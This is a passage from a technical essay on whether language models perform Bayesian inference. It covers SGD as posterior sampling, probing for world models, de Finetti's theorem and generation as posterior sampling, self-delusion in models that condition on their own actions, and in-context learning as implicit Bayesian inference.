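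The reading is still useful because it identifies where a language model's prior comes from. The model's expectations about how often authors are careless, or how often news reports are accurate, come from the training data D and reflect its selection effects and falsehoods. This prior is over situations, p(w), and fitting it doesn't produce a probability distribution over the weights.

### A birthday the weights never kept

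A single setting of the weights can still represent uncertainty about a fact. Suppose a minor painter's month of birth appears in only one training document, and the network lacks the capacity to store it. After compression, the network cannot distinguish her from thousands of other painters, whose birthdays are spread evenly over the year, so it makes the same forecast for all of them. If it gives each month a probability of 1/12, its log loss is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits per painter. If it puts 90% on one month and divides the rest evenly among the other eleven, its average loss is 6.2 bits, because the month it favours is usually wrong. Minimising log loss therefore favours the even forecast.

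This is the same kind of average as in Corielli's text-only law, with the birth month as the unknown circumstance. Corielli's predictor averages because the text never contained the missing information, whereas here D contained the month but the weights lost it.

The model's uncertainty about the month is epistemic, because reading the document would remove it. But the model gives each month a probability of 1/12, just as it would if the uncertainty were aleatoric, as with a draw from a well-shuffled deck of twelve cards. Averaging the forecasts of twelve trained networks, each certain of a different month, would also give 1/12 for each. The disagreement between those networks would show that the fact was unknown, but with a single network, there are no other forecasts to compare. The model can still write a definite month, because sampling picks one even when all twelve are equally probable.

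This calculation gives the prediction that minimises log loss if the network treats the painters alike, but a real network may not. If it has learned an accidental association between her surname and June, it may answer "June" with high probability, and this error on a single rare prompt will hardly affect its training loss.

### Is training itself Bayesian sampling?

Another network trained on the same data from different starting weights might associate the surname with March. Bayesian inference would keep both networks, weighted by p(θ | D), but training keeps only one. For some years, researchers explored whether this one network is at least a random draw from the posterior over weights.

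The idea relies on the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Most neural network training uses this method, usually in a variant such as Adam. At each step, the algorithm takes a small random batch of examples, computes how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves them slightly in that direction. The learning rate controls the size of the move. Because batches differ, the weights keep jittering even near a minimum of the loss.

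Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that the jitter can imitate a posterior. For a single weight near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature a, the jitter settles into a bell curve with variance

ηc / (2Sa)

where η is the learning rate, S the batch size and c the variance of the gradient from one example. With N training examples, the Bayesian posterior near the minimum is a bell curve with variance 1/(Na). The two match if η = 2S/(Nc). An engineer could therefore choose a constant learning rate that makes the algorithm wander over the plausible weights roughly as often as Bayes' rule says it should.

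This required assuming that the noise was Gaussian (bell-shaped), that its variance stayed the same throughout the region, that the steps were small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss was quadratic around its minimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent (2017)* describes a similar condition for networks with many weights, where the noise would have to be equally strong in every direction. Mandt and colleagues also had to set the learning rate for this purpose, whereas classical training lowers it over time so that the jitter dies away.

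Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared networks by their outputs rather than their individual weights. They trained between ten thousand and a million networks on each of several small two-way classification tasks, including film reviews and images of digits and clothing. They stopped training each network once it classified every training example correctly, and recorded its answers on a test set. They compared how often training produced each set of answers with its Bayesian posterior probability, which is the probability that a network with random weights would give those answers, given that it also classified the training examples correctly. They estimated this probability with Gaussian processes, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks.

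The two probabilities correlated closely, although the posterior probabilities of different answer sets varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, and that gradient descent makes only a second-order difference.

Later work has challenged Mandt and colleagues' version of the idea more than Mingard and colleagues'. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, point out that real networks don't have bowl-shaped minima, because the loss stays flat in many directions. They instead describe training as diffusion through a porous material. In their theory, training can settle locally into a distorted version of the posterior that favours regions the algorithm can easily reach.

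In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) question whether training settles at all. They find that with steps of realistic size, the continuous approximation drops terms as large as some that it keeps. In their one-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.5, an average curvature of 1 and a curvature variance of 3.5 between batches, the approximation predicts a stable spread but the actual algorithm diverges. In nearly flat directions, the spread keeps growing with the number of steps, so there is no stable distribution to compare with the posterior.

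Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". They endorse a weaker claim, that training ends in each separate region of low loss with probability roughly proportional to the region's size, but doesn't sample correctly within it. They also estimated the size of such a region for Pythia 31M, a tiny language model, as the chance that random starting weights would behave almost identically to the trained model. That chance is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

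The bias toward large regions of weight space may help explain why a network trained on finite data does well on new text, but it doesn't make generation an average over weights. Even a perfect sampler would return only one set of weights θ per training run, so the model's forecasts would come from a single draw.

### Looking for a world inside the weights

If predicting text well requires a model of what the text describes, researchers should be able to find one inside trained networks. In *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) looked for one in small language models from around 2019. The texts were instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids, and passages from text adventure games.

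A probe, here a simple linear formula, predicted each object's current condition from the network's internal numbers. It was fully correct for about 75% of the beakers and at least 95% of the objects in the games. But assuming that no beaker ever changed would have been correct for 63% of the beakers, and the probe's accuracy for entire scenes was much lower. Andreas grants that the networks may mostly be keeping the latest text about each object and what that text implies.

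*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents (2026)* cites Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, as evidence that representations of a world can emerge from next-token prediction. *Three-in-One World Model (2026)* adds that the network had no prior knowledge of the rules, but also cites Bender and Koller's argument that text alone does not fully determine its meaning. Othello is an easy case in this respect because a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, which ordinary text rarely does for the situation it describes.

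Vafa and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in 2024. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The best model, trained on random walks, chose legal turns 99% of the time. Yet the street map reconstructed from its outputs looked nothing like Manhattan, and the model's performance fell sharply when they forced detours on three quarters of the moves. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true map.

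Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the model trained on random walks. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy. To check that the model used this information, they overwrote its encoded position with an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn then led from the new position to the destination in at least one trial. The map was less accurate for streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and a legal turn, the model's representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77% of streets.

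The failures came from errors in the model's representation of its location. The model represents 4,516 intersections with overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger and lead the model to treat an illegal turn as legal. This happened mostly on long rides far from the destination, which the training data almost never included. Removing the interference eliminated between 63% and 90% of the probability of illegal turns, depending on the type of failure.

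The weights must capture the streets, while the model has to infer the taxi's position, part of the hidden situation w, from the prompt. Vafa and colleagues' tests couldn't distinguish a bad map from a bad inference about position, because either one produces illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues' interventions could, and their results for this model mostly point to bad inference about position.

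The model also gives similar patterns to intersections that allow the same turns, so confusing two of them often causes no immediate error. Beckmann and colleagues note that Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study, whose cases include orbital mechanics, also found that sequence models tend to group states that allow the same next moves. This grouping is enough to predict the next step, but it may blur differences that matter for other questions. Similarly, Kepler's ellipses can be used to predict a planet's position without a law of gravity, so accurate predictions of orbits don't show that a model has learned one.

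Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested whether networks learn what their training data imply in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which, for example, moving left always undoes moving right. They trained small networks on 95% of the moves and tested them on the rest, which could be deduced from the rule and the training moves. Networks trained to predict each next state learned the training moves but did no better than chance on the implied ones. Of the wrong answers, 64% copied the result of the other action.

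Hiding the intermediate states made the network work out where two moves in a row would lead, and this raised average accuracy to 96% for three of the four nontrivial types of rule. Even then, a network needed at most 1,200 training steps to learn all the moves it saw, but 16,000 to get half of the implied ones right. This difference did not show up in its loss on the training moves. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 49% when one implied move had to be inferred from another.

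Pretrained language models with up to 4 billion weights had similar trouble with facts about 512 renamed people. After further training on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", they inferred facts about grandparents and about predecessors and successors only 1% of the time on average. Sentences that left out the middle person, such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", raised this to 73% for grandparents and 45% for predecessors and successors. Neither wording taught the models to infer from "Dana's parent is Ines" that Ines's child is Dana.

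A reasoner who treated all these sentences as evidence about one family would make that inference at once. A model can predict every training sentence perfectly without it, so minimizing log loss doesn't require it. The inference is also harder to learn when parents have several children, since "Ines's child is" then has more than one right answer. In an artificial world where every parent had one child, a network trained with hidden intermediate states got 99% of such cases right. When each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, accuracy fell to 63%.

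## Is generating text the same as sampling a possible world?

A model that gives each month a probability of 1/12 for an obscure painter's birthday still has to write one month when it samples. That month joins the context, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. If the month is June, a later sentence about her birthday party will probably mention warm weather. Each draw seems to add a little more detail to a possible world that the text could be describing.

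This is exactly right for some kinds of sequence, by a theorem that the statistician Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s. But the same feedback can mislead a model that has to answer questions about the actual world.

### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items. Flips of a coin with unknown bias are an example. With a uniform prior, the forecasting formula from the first section gives three heads followed by a tail a probability of

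1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20

and a tail followed by three heads a probability of

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20

The individual forecasts differ, but their product is the same. The flips aren't independent, though, since every head makes the next head more likely.

De Finetti's theorem says that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity w and then generated every item independently from the same distribution given w. In symbols, if reordering never changes the probability, there is a prior p(w) such that for every n

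p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | w) × … × p(xₙ | w) p(w) dw

The assumption concerns only things one could observe, and the hidden quantity w follows from it. Ye and Namkoong stress that w depends entirely on the infinite sequence. For the coin, w is the long-run share of heads. Uncertainty about w is therefore uncertainty about items that nobody has seen yet.

The sequence must be one that could go on forever. Suppose a bag contains one red and one blue ball, and someone draws both. The two draws are exchangeable, but their colours always differ. No hidden bias could produce that, because a coin with bias b gives the same result twice with probability b² + (1 − b)², which is at least 1/2.

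Now suppose a forecaster has seen n items and generates more by sampling from the posterior predictive, one item at a time, feeding each one back in. By the chain rule, this draws a whole continuation from p(xₙ₊₁, …, x_m | x₁, …, xₙ). Dividing de Finetti's formula for m items by the formula for n items gives

p(xₙ₊₁, …, x_m | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | w) × … × p(x_m | w) p(w | x₁, …, xₙ) dw

The right-hand side describes another procedure, which draws one w from the posterior and generates all the remaining items from it without consulting earlier items. Any given continuation is equally likely under both procedures. The forecaster who works one item at a time never explicitly picks a w, but conditioning on the items already generated has the same effect.

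The coin that gave three heads and one tail shows this on a small scale. Feeding the first generated flip back in, the probability that the next two flips are both heads is 2/3 × 5/7 = 10/21, or about 0.48. Drawing a bias from the posterior and flipping twice gives the same figure:

∫ b² × 20b³(1 − b) db = 20 × (1/6 − 1/7) = 10/21

A forecaster who ignored the first generated flip and used 2/3 twice would get 4/9, or about 0.44. The plug-in forecaster would get 9/16, or about 0.56.

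### Where long runs settle

If the forecaster keeps going for thousands of flips, the early ones matter most. Several tails at the start lower the forecast probability of heads, which makes further tails more likely. After a thousand flips, one more hardly changes the forecast. So the share of heads settles at a different value in each run.

Those values follow a Beta(4,2) posterior, with density 20b³(1 − b). They average 2/3, but the middle 90% range from about 0.34 to 0.92, and 19% of runs settle below one half. Long runs from the plug-in forecaster all settle at 3/4.

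The spread between runs therefore measures the forecaster's epistemic uncertainty. The variance of the settled values is 2/63, exactly the part of the next flip's variance that came from not knowing the bias. Shorter runs add some pure chance. The share of heads in m generated flips has variance

2/63 + (4/21)/m

Chance accounts for six sevenths of this variance with a single generated flip and about 1% with 500. More real data shrink the spread of the settled values. Their standard deviation is 0.18 after four real flips and about 0.02 after 400 real flips with 300 heads.

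Generated flips can't shrink it, however many there are. One generated flip moves the forecast to 5/7 or 4/7, and the average of these, weighted by how often each occurs, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as the forecast before the flip. This is the martingale property, and a later section describes tests of whether large language models have it. A long run of generated flips leaves the forecaster nearly certain of the coin's bias, but another run would leave the forecaster just as certain of a different bias.

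Long runs also solve the first section's problem of telling whether a forecast near 50% reflects ignorance or genuine randomness. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) compares a fair coin with one that always lands on the same side, when nobody knows which side. The forecast for the next flip is 50% heads for both coins. But every long run generated for the fair coin is about half heads, while each run for the other coin is all heads or all tails.

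The painter's birthday is like the coin that always lands on the same side. An ideal model would generate different months in different texts but the same month throughout each text. This pattern would show that the model's uncertainty is about a fixed fact. Jesson and colleagues' method for estimating hallucination rates also relies on repeated generation.

### Questionnaires, documents and words

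As the previous section noted, the theorem applies to units such as documents or question-and-answer pairs, not to the tokens of ordinary text. Ye and Namkoong imagine a model that has read some of a patient's answers to a mental health questionnaire. Generating answers to the remaining questions many times would show how uncertain the patient's condition still is. The patient's condition corresponds to the coin's bias, and each answer to a flip.

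Generating text still samples exactly from the model's distribution over texts. But that distribution might not be a mixture over sensible situations, so a sampled text might not describe a coherent world. The networks in the previous section that learned who Dana's parent was, but not who that parent's child was, could easily produce a text that contradicts itself.

Even when the data are exchangeable, a network has to learn that order doesn't matter. Ye and Namkoong tested this on the hidden-slope sequences from the previous section, including versions with several slopes. They showed a network some real pairs, then had it generate 200 more and fitted a line to the result, repeating the generation and fitting 100 times. If generation amounts to sampling from the posterior, the fitted slopes should be distributed like the exact posterior, which can be calculated here.

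A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 9 million weights did poorly. Like most transformers, GPT-2 receives the position of each item, and removing that information helped considerably. Ye and Namkoong also tried shuffling the training sequences, and penalising the network when its forecast for the next item differed from its forecast for the one after. A network with 0.2 million weights, designed so that the order of earlier pairs didn't matter, gave the best results by orders of magnitude.

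That network also needed sufficiently long training sequences. With one slope, the KL divergence between its draws and the exact posterior was 10.7 after training on sequences of two pairs, 0.08 with eight pairs and 0.02 with 128. With eight slopes, it was still 6.2 after training on sequences of eight pairs, and 0.19 with 128. These experiments convincingly show that generation can work as posterior sampling, but they used artificial data and networks built or trained for the purpose. They give little reason to expect the same precision from a language model that has never had to treat order as irrelevant.

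A text's topic depends little on word order. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, reasoned that a network trained to predict the next word should therefore learn to represent a document's mixture of topics. They first created 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words each. Every document had its own mixture of five topics, and to generate each word they drew a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. Word order was irrelevant, so de Finetti's theorem applied exactly.

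Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer on these documents, then used a linear read-out of its internal state to recover the topics. The read-out identified a document's main topic 83% of the time when most documents concentrated on a few topics, and 71% of the time when the mixtures were more even. A standard statistical topic model, which they used as an upper bound, scored 87% and 80%. A network trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one did equally well in the easier case but scored only 47% in the harder one.

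The read-outs worked well only on documents from the topics the transformer had trained on, so the training seems to have mattered. But a simple table of words, trained directly to predict the topics, scored 79% in the harder case, so much of the information is easy to get from the words alone. Zhang and colleagues also found topic information in GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's BERT when these models read natural text, where the theorem doesn't strictly apply. They had to compare the models with the topic model's estimates there, because nobody knows the true topic mixture of a newspaper article. As in Tsvilodub and colleagues' flight experiment, finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

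### Imaginary readers

Cai and colleagues apply posterior sampling to a practical problem. Suppose a news site has ten new articles and wants to find out which one readers like best while losing as few clicks as possible. For each article, a model reads the headline and the record of clicks so far. It then generates the reactions of 500 more readers, adding each reaction to the context before generating the next. The site recommends the article with the highest imaginary click rate, discards the imaginary data, and records whether the real reader clicked.

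Each imaginary click rate is approximately a draw from the posterior, so the site recommends each article about as often as that article is likely to be the best one. This strategy is called Thompson sampling. The imaginary click rates of articles with few real readers vary widely, so one of these articles sometimes has the highest rate. The site then recommends it and collects more data on how often readers click on it.

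To sample a possible world, the model has to feed its own output back in as it generates. Cai and colleagues tried two shortcuts with the same trained model, on a site that recommends articles. When they generated only one reader's reaction per article, the site never stopped switching between articles at random, because the noise in a single reaction outweighed any difference in quality. Generating many readers' reactions without feeding any back removed the noise, but it also removed the uncertainty about each article, so the site recommended the current favourite and learned too little about the others.

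The method also produced accurate ranges of uncertainty on real articles from a Microsoft news dataset. For 2,280 articles held out of training, the ranges contained the true click rate as often as they should. Ranges based on the variation among 50 separately trained networks did very badly. Cai and colleagues attribute this to what the variation measures, which is uncertainty about the average click rate of articles with a certain kind of headline, whereas the site has to estimate the click rate of one particular article. In the terms used here, an ensemble measures uncertainty about the weights, but most of the uncertainty in this case was about w. Using headlines in addition to clicks improved the recommendations only modestly.

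Cai and colleagues can justify sampling this way with the chain rule alone, without de Finetti's theorem, if the quantity of interest is the click rate among a fixed number of readers. That rate depends only on those readers' clicks, so a correct model generates it with the right probabilities. This holds even if the article has no hidden quality or the probability of a sequence of clicks depends on their order. When de Finetti's theorem applies, it adds that each generated sequence corresponds to one hypothesis about a lasting hidden quantity.

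### The prize and the frog

In the news example, the model's imaginary readers are separate from the record of what real readers did. But when a model writes an answer, its own words go into the same context as the user's.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the danger with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand. Here w is the location of the prize, which is equally likely to be in either box.

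The model predicts the expert's games correctly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once its context shows that the expert has opened box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty. If the model plays the game itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random by sampling from its own forecast. Suppose it picks box 1 and adds this choice to its context. It again predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert in the records always found the prize, but half the time the box will contain a frog.

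The model has treated its own choice as evidence of what an expert had seen. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, or self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, which statisticians write as do(box 1). An intervention affects what happens afterwards but is no evidence about its own causes. The forecast then averages over the prior for w:

p(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ p(prize | w, box 1) p(w) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

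More generally, after an action a and an outcome o, the two ways of updating are

conditioning: p(w | a, o) ∝ p(w) × p(a | w) × p(o | w, a)

intervening: p(w | do(a), o) ∝ p(w) × p(o | w, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Intervening leaves out p(a | w), the probability that an expert who knew w would have chosen that action. The model still learns from its actions, but only through their effects.

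Two slot machines show how much this can matter. Suppose the good machine pays out 60% of the time and the bad one 40%, and the expert plays the good one 90% of the time. The model tries machine 1 and loses. Treating its choice as an intervention, it should lower its probability that machine 1 is the good one from 0.5 to 0.4. If it conditions on its own choice, the probability instead becomes

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18/0.21 ≈ 0.86

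The model has become more confident in machine 1 despite the loss. Each time it plays that machine, its own choice multiplies the odds by nine and a loss divides them by only 1.5, so its mistaken belief would grow stronger even if it lost every time.

*Shaking the foundations* reports simulations of a similar game with five machines and twenty rounds. In two of the three runs where the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the wrong machine. In one of these, it played machine 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won only five times. In the three runs with interventions, the model tried more machines early on and mostly played the best one by the end. Six short runs are only an illustration, but their results match what the formulas predict.

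Applying the remedy to a language model is harder. Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what, and a model trained only on text has no access to the hidden information that the writers used. It may not be clear what kind of information is missing. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can also learn to treat its own actions as interventions, using error signals based on what the expert would have done in its place. This requires an expert who can see the hidden information during training.

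The delusion disappears if the hidden information w is also in the model's context. The model's own choice then gives no further evidence about w, so conditioning and intervening give the same forecast. Similarly, a model that has the relevant document in its prompt has less reason to treat its own sentences as evidence of what the document says.

### Fiction and fact

Ortega and colleagues point out that the right calculation depends on the order of cause and effect. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there, and the model would be right to predict that with certainty.

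When a novelist writes that the butler owned the knife, that becomes true in the novel, and the rest of the story has to be consistent with it. A model writing a story should therefore condition on its own earlier sentences as fully as if someone else had written them. The same applies to a model that generates imaginary readers or coin flips, provided it generates the outcomes as well as the choices. In an imagined game with the two boxes, the model would always find the prize, and each game would be a good sample of how the expert plays.

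A factual answer is about something that was settled before the answer was written. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that answers a question about a research paper without knowing who wrote it. The model guesses "Maxwell", and the guess becomes part of its context. In its training data, people who named an author usually had some reason to, so the model treats the name as good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. It may then continue as if this were true, perhaps by describing Maxwell's other work. The answer may be an excellent sample of a possible world, since its sentences all fit together, but the only evidence for Maxwell was the model's own random draw.

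A language model would gain little by ignoring its own words. Suppose it has written that the painter was born in June, and her birthday comes up again. If the earlier sentence counts as an intervention, all twelve months are still equally probable, so a model that samples a month again will contradict itself eleven times in twelve. On average, no more of its statements will be true than if it had treated the sentence as evidence and repeated June, which would be consistent but probably false. A truthful answer would say that her birth month is unknown, but sampling from the twelve months never produces that answer.

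### A player who expects to blunder

Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure in which the hidden quantity is the player's character. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses, so the best strategy is to play diamonds throughout.

The model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a heart win half their games, while those who start with a diamond win only a quarter, because they usually fail to play the other two diamonds. If a user asks the model for the moves of a winning player, it starts with a heart with probability

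(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3

This is true of past winners. But if the model started with a diamond, it would play two more, since only players who did so won from there. It avoids diamonds because other players would not have followed the first with two more. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It makes the model too cautious, so it wins 2/3 of its games when it could win all of them.

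Training a larger model on more records of the same kind would not fix the problem, because the model's predictions are already correct. Douglas and colleagues propose training the model on records of its own games instead. In the card game, the next model would learn from a player who always follows up an opening diamond correctly. Conditioning on winning then raises the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, and further rounds of retraining raise it to 2/3 and 4/5. The share of games won rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process converges to the best strategy.

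Retraining the model on records of its own games also corrects its delusion about the boxes. It wins the prize in only half of those games, so it learns to predict a 50% chance of winning. Douglas and colleagues confirmed both effects in simple artificial games using Decision Transformers, which are sequence models that generate actions to reach a given reward.

The feedback has to come from outside the model, and in these games it comes from the actual outcome. If a model guesses "Maxwell" and nobody checks, training on the resulting text would only teach the model that papers like this one are by Maxwell. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback, which developers use to turn language models into assistants, may help partly because it provides feedback from outside the model.

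### Do errors breed more errors?

Suppose a model writes a list of capital cities, imitating the careful and careless authors from the Australian example. The careless authors write 30% of texts. They name Sydney as Australia's capital two times in three, and Istanbul as Turkey's equally often. Before the model has written anything, the probability that it will get Turkey's capital wrong is 0.20.

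If the model samples "Sydney", only a careless author could have written the text so far, and the probability of "Istanbul" rises to 0.67. If it samples "Canberra", the probability that the author is careless falls to 0.125 and the probability of "Istanbul" to 0.08. A wrong answer sampled by chance therefore makes the next error about eight times as likely as a correct answer would.

But the average error rate is still 0.20, because 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.20. The mistakes are just more clustered, so the probability of getting both capitals wrong is 0.13 instead of the 0.04 it would be if they were independent. Human writing has the same clusters, so this is correct behaviour for a model that imitates documents. It's a defect for a user who wants to know the capital of Turkey, since the answer shouldn't depend on whether the model happened to get Australia's right.

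Something else must go wrong for errors to become more common as a text gets longer. The model's distribution p(x | θ) may differ from the distribution q of real text, and small differences may accumulate. The chain rule limits this, because the KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over real texts. Cai and colleagues use the same fact to show that the error in their generated readers is at most the number of articles times the model's excess log loss per article.

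The divergences add up over tokens, so the total can be large for a long text. Suppose a model's excess loss is 0.0001 per token, measured with natural logarithms. Over a thousand tokens this adds up to 0.1, and by a standard inequality, no kind of error can then be more than √(0.1/2), or 22 percentage points, more common in generated texts than in real ones. If the excess loss is 0.01 per token, the total is 10 and the inequality guarantees nothing. A long text can therefore go badly wrong even if the model's forecasts along real texts are all quite good, because a mistake may create a context that real authors almost never produce and that training hardly prepared the model for.

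When a model's predictions guide actions, its errors also affect which data it receives. If the model gives an article less than a 1/T chance of being the best, a news site that uses Cai and colleagues' method will recommend it less than once on average over T readers. This usually helps, because the site shows hopeless articles to few readers. But if the model's estimate from the headline is wrong, hardly any real clicks will arrive to correct it. Cai and colleagues construct a case where even a small error in the prior causes a loss per reader that persists no matter how many readers there are.

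## Do small trained transformers carry out Bayesian updating?

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for a newspaper article, so researchers can't check whether a language model's forecasts match it. Instead, they design their own data source, train a small network on it from scratch, and compare the network's forecasts with the exact Bayesian ones, as Ye and Namkoong did with hidden slopes.

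### Names and nationalities

The modern version of the Bayesian claim comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay the same. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples.

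Xie and colleagues study documents produced by hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Each document has its own randomly drawn concept w, which sets the probabilities of the moves. In short biographies, the concept might make the model usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A network that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Xie and colleagues argue that it can then also infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

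Let S be the examples and w* the concept behind them. By Bayes' rule, the examples multiply the odds of any rival concept w against w* by p(S | w) / p(S | w*). If each new example shrinks this ratio by some average factor, the rival's probability falls exponentially and only w* is left. But a prompt joins its examples in ways a normal document wouldn't. A biography would follow "German" with an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps to Mahatma Gandhi. The right concept can make such jumps very improbable, so they can count as evidence against it.

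Suppose the tokens inside an example are three times as probable under the right concept as under its only rival, while each join is half as probable. The odds on the right concept then grow by a factor of 1.5 per example, and ten examples raise its probability from 50% to 98%. If each join is only a quarter as probable, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.75 per example, and ten examples lower the probability to 5%. The condition in Xie and colleagues' theorem is that the evidence inside an example outweighs the worst that the joins can do:

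KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_join

Each KL term is the average evidence that one of the example's k tokens provides against the rival, and the ε terms bound the misleading evidence from how examples start and how they are joined. Longer examples add terms only to the left side. If the condition holds for every rival, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit.

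The theorem also requires that the right concept is among those in the training data, that this concept allows every transition between states, and that the separator between examples isn't much more typical of some other concept. Most importantly, it assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. The theorem is therefore about the distribution of the documents, and would apply equally to a lookup table. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network behaves the same way.

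Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Networks trained on these documents were more accurate when prompts contained more examples and longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompts came from five new concepts.

Some results fit the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer answered correctly 81% of the time and a 16-layer one 85%, although their loss on ordinary documents was the same. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens one after another, reached 96% with a slightly higher loss. Prompts that list examples are rare, so they hardly affect the average loss. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.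 An exact Bayesian predictor would also be somewhat sensitive to order here, because the training documents aren't exchangeable, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the change this explains.

### Networks trained to output posterior predictions

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), Müller, Hollmann and colleagues train transformers to approximate Bayesian inference. They draw a random task from a prior, generate a small dataset from it, hide one of the answers, and train the network to predict the hidden answer from the rest. This is amortised inference, as with the coin records discussed earlier, and the training loss again equals the expected KL divergence from the true posterior predictive plus a constant.

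They tested the method on Gaussian processes, which define a prior over curves and let the posterior be calculated exactly. The network's average forecasts and uncertainty ranges were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match stayed close for datasets of up to 2,000 points and improved with more training.

If the smoothness and scale of the curves are also unknown, no exact answer is available. Müller and colleagues could still compare methods by their loss, because the unknown constant in it is the same for every method. Their network came closer to the true posterior predictive than two standard approximations, and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

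The network received no information about the order of the data points, which made its task easier. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from forecasts to hidden quantities. For several common statistical models, the method produced posterior samples similar in quality to those from established algorithms.

Other comparisons with exact answers also found good but imperfect matches. *Universal priors* (2026) used priors with only two, five or ten candidate distributions, so that the exact Bayesian estimate was easy to compute. The difference between the transformer's estimates and the exact ones was small compared with the exact estimates' own excess error. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a ten-layer transformer approximated the Bayesian predictor in a range of settings, but this got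 harder with more dimensions and more components in the prior.

### Which prior does the network use?

In most of these experiments, the network received new tasks throughout training. If it instead sees the same few tasks repeatedly, more than one prior is reasonable. Suppose all the training records come from just two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.6. After three heads and one tail, a forecaster who knows this gives the second coin a probability of 0.93 and forecasts heads with probability 0.57. A forecaster who regards every bias as possible forecasts heads with probability 2/3, as before. The first forecaster does better on the training coins. But for a new coin that nearly always lands heads, the first forecaster's probability of heads cannot exceed 0.6, however many heads come up.

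*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) calls these the memorising and the generalising predictor. Both follow Bayes' rule exactly. The memorising predictor's prior contains only the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer resembles. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers. Each example had eight inputs and one output, which was the sum of each input multiplied by the corresponding hidden number, plus noise. The network saw up to 16 examples of a task. Here the generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that pulls estimates towards zero.

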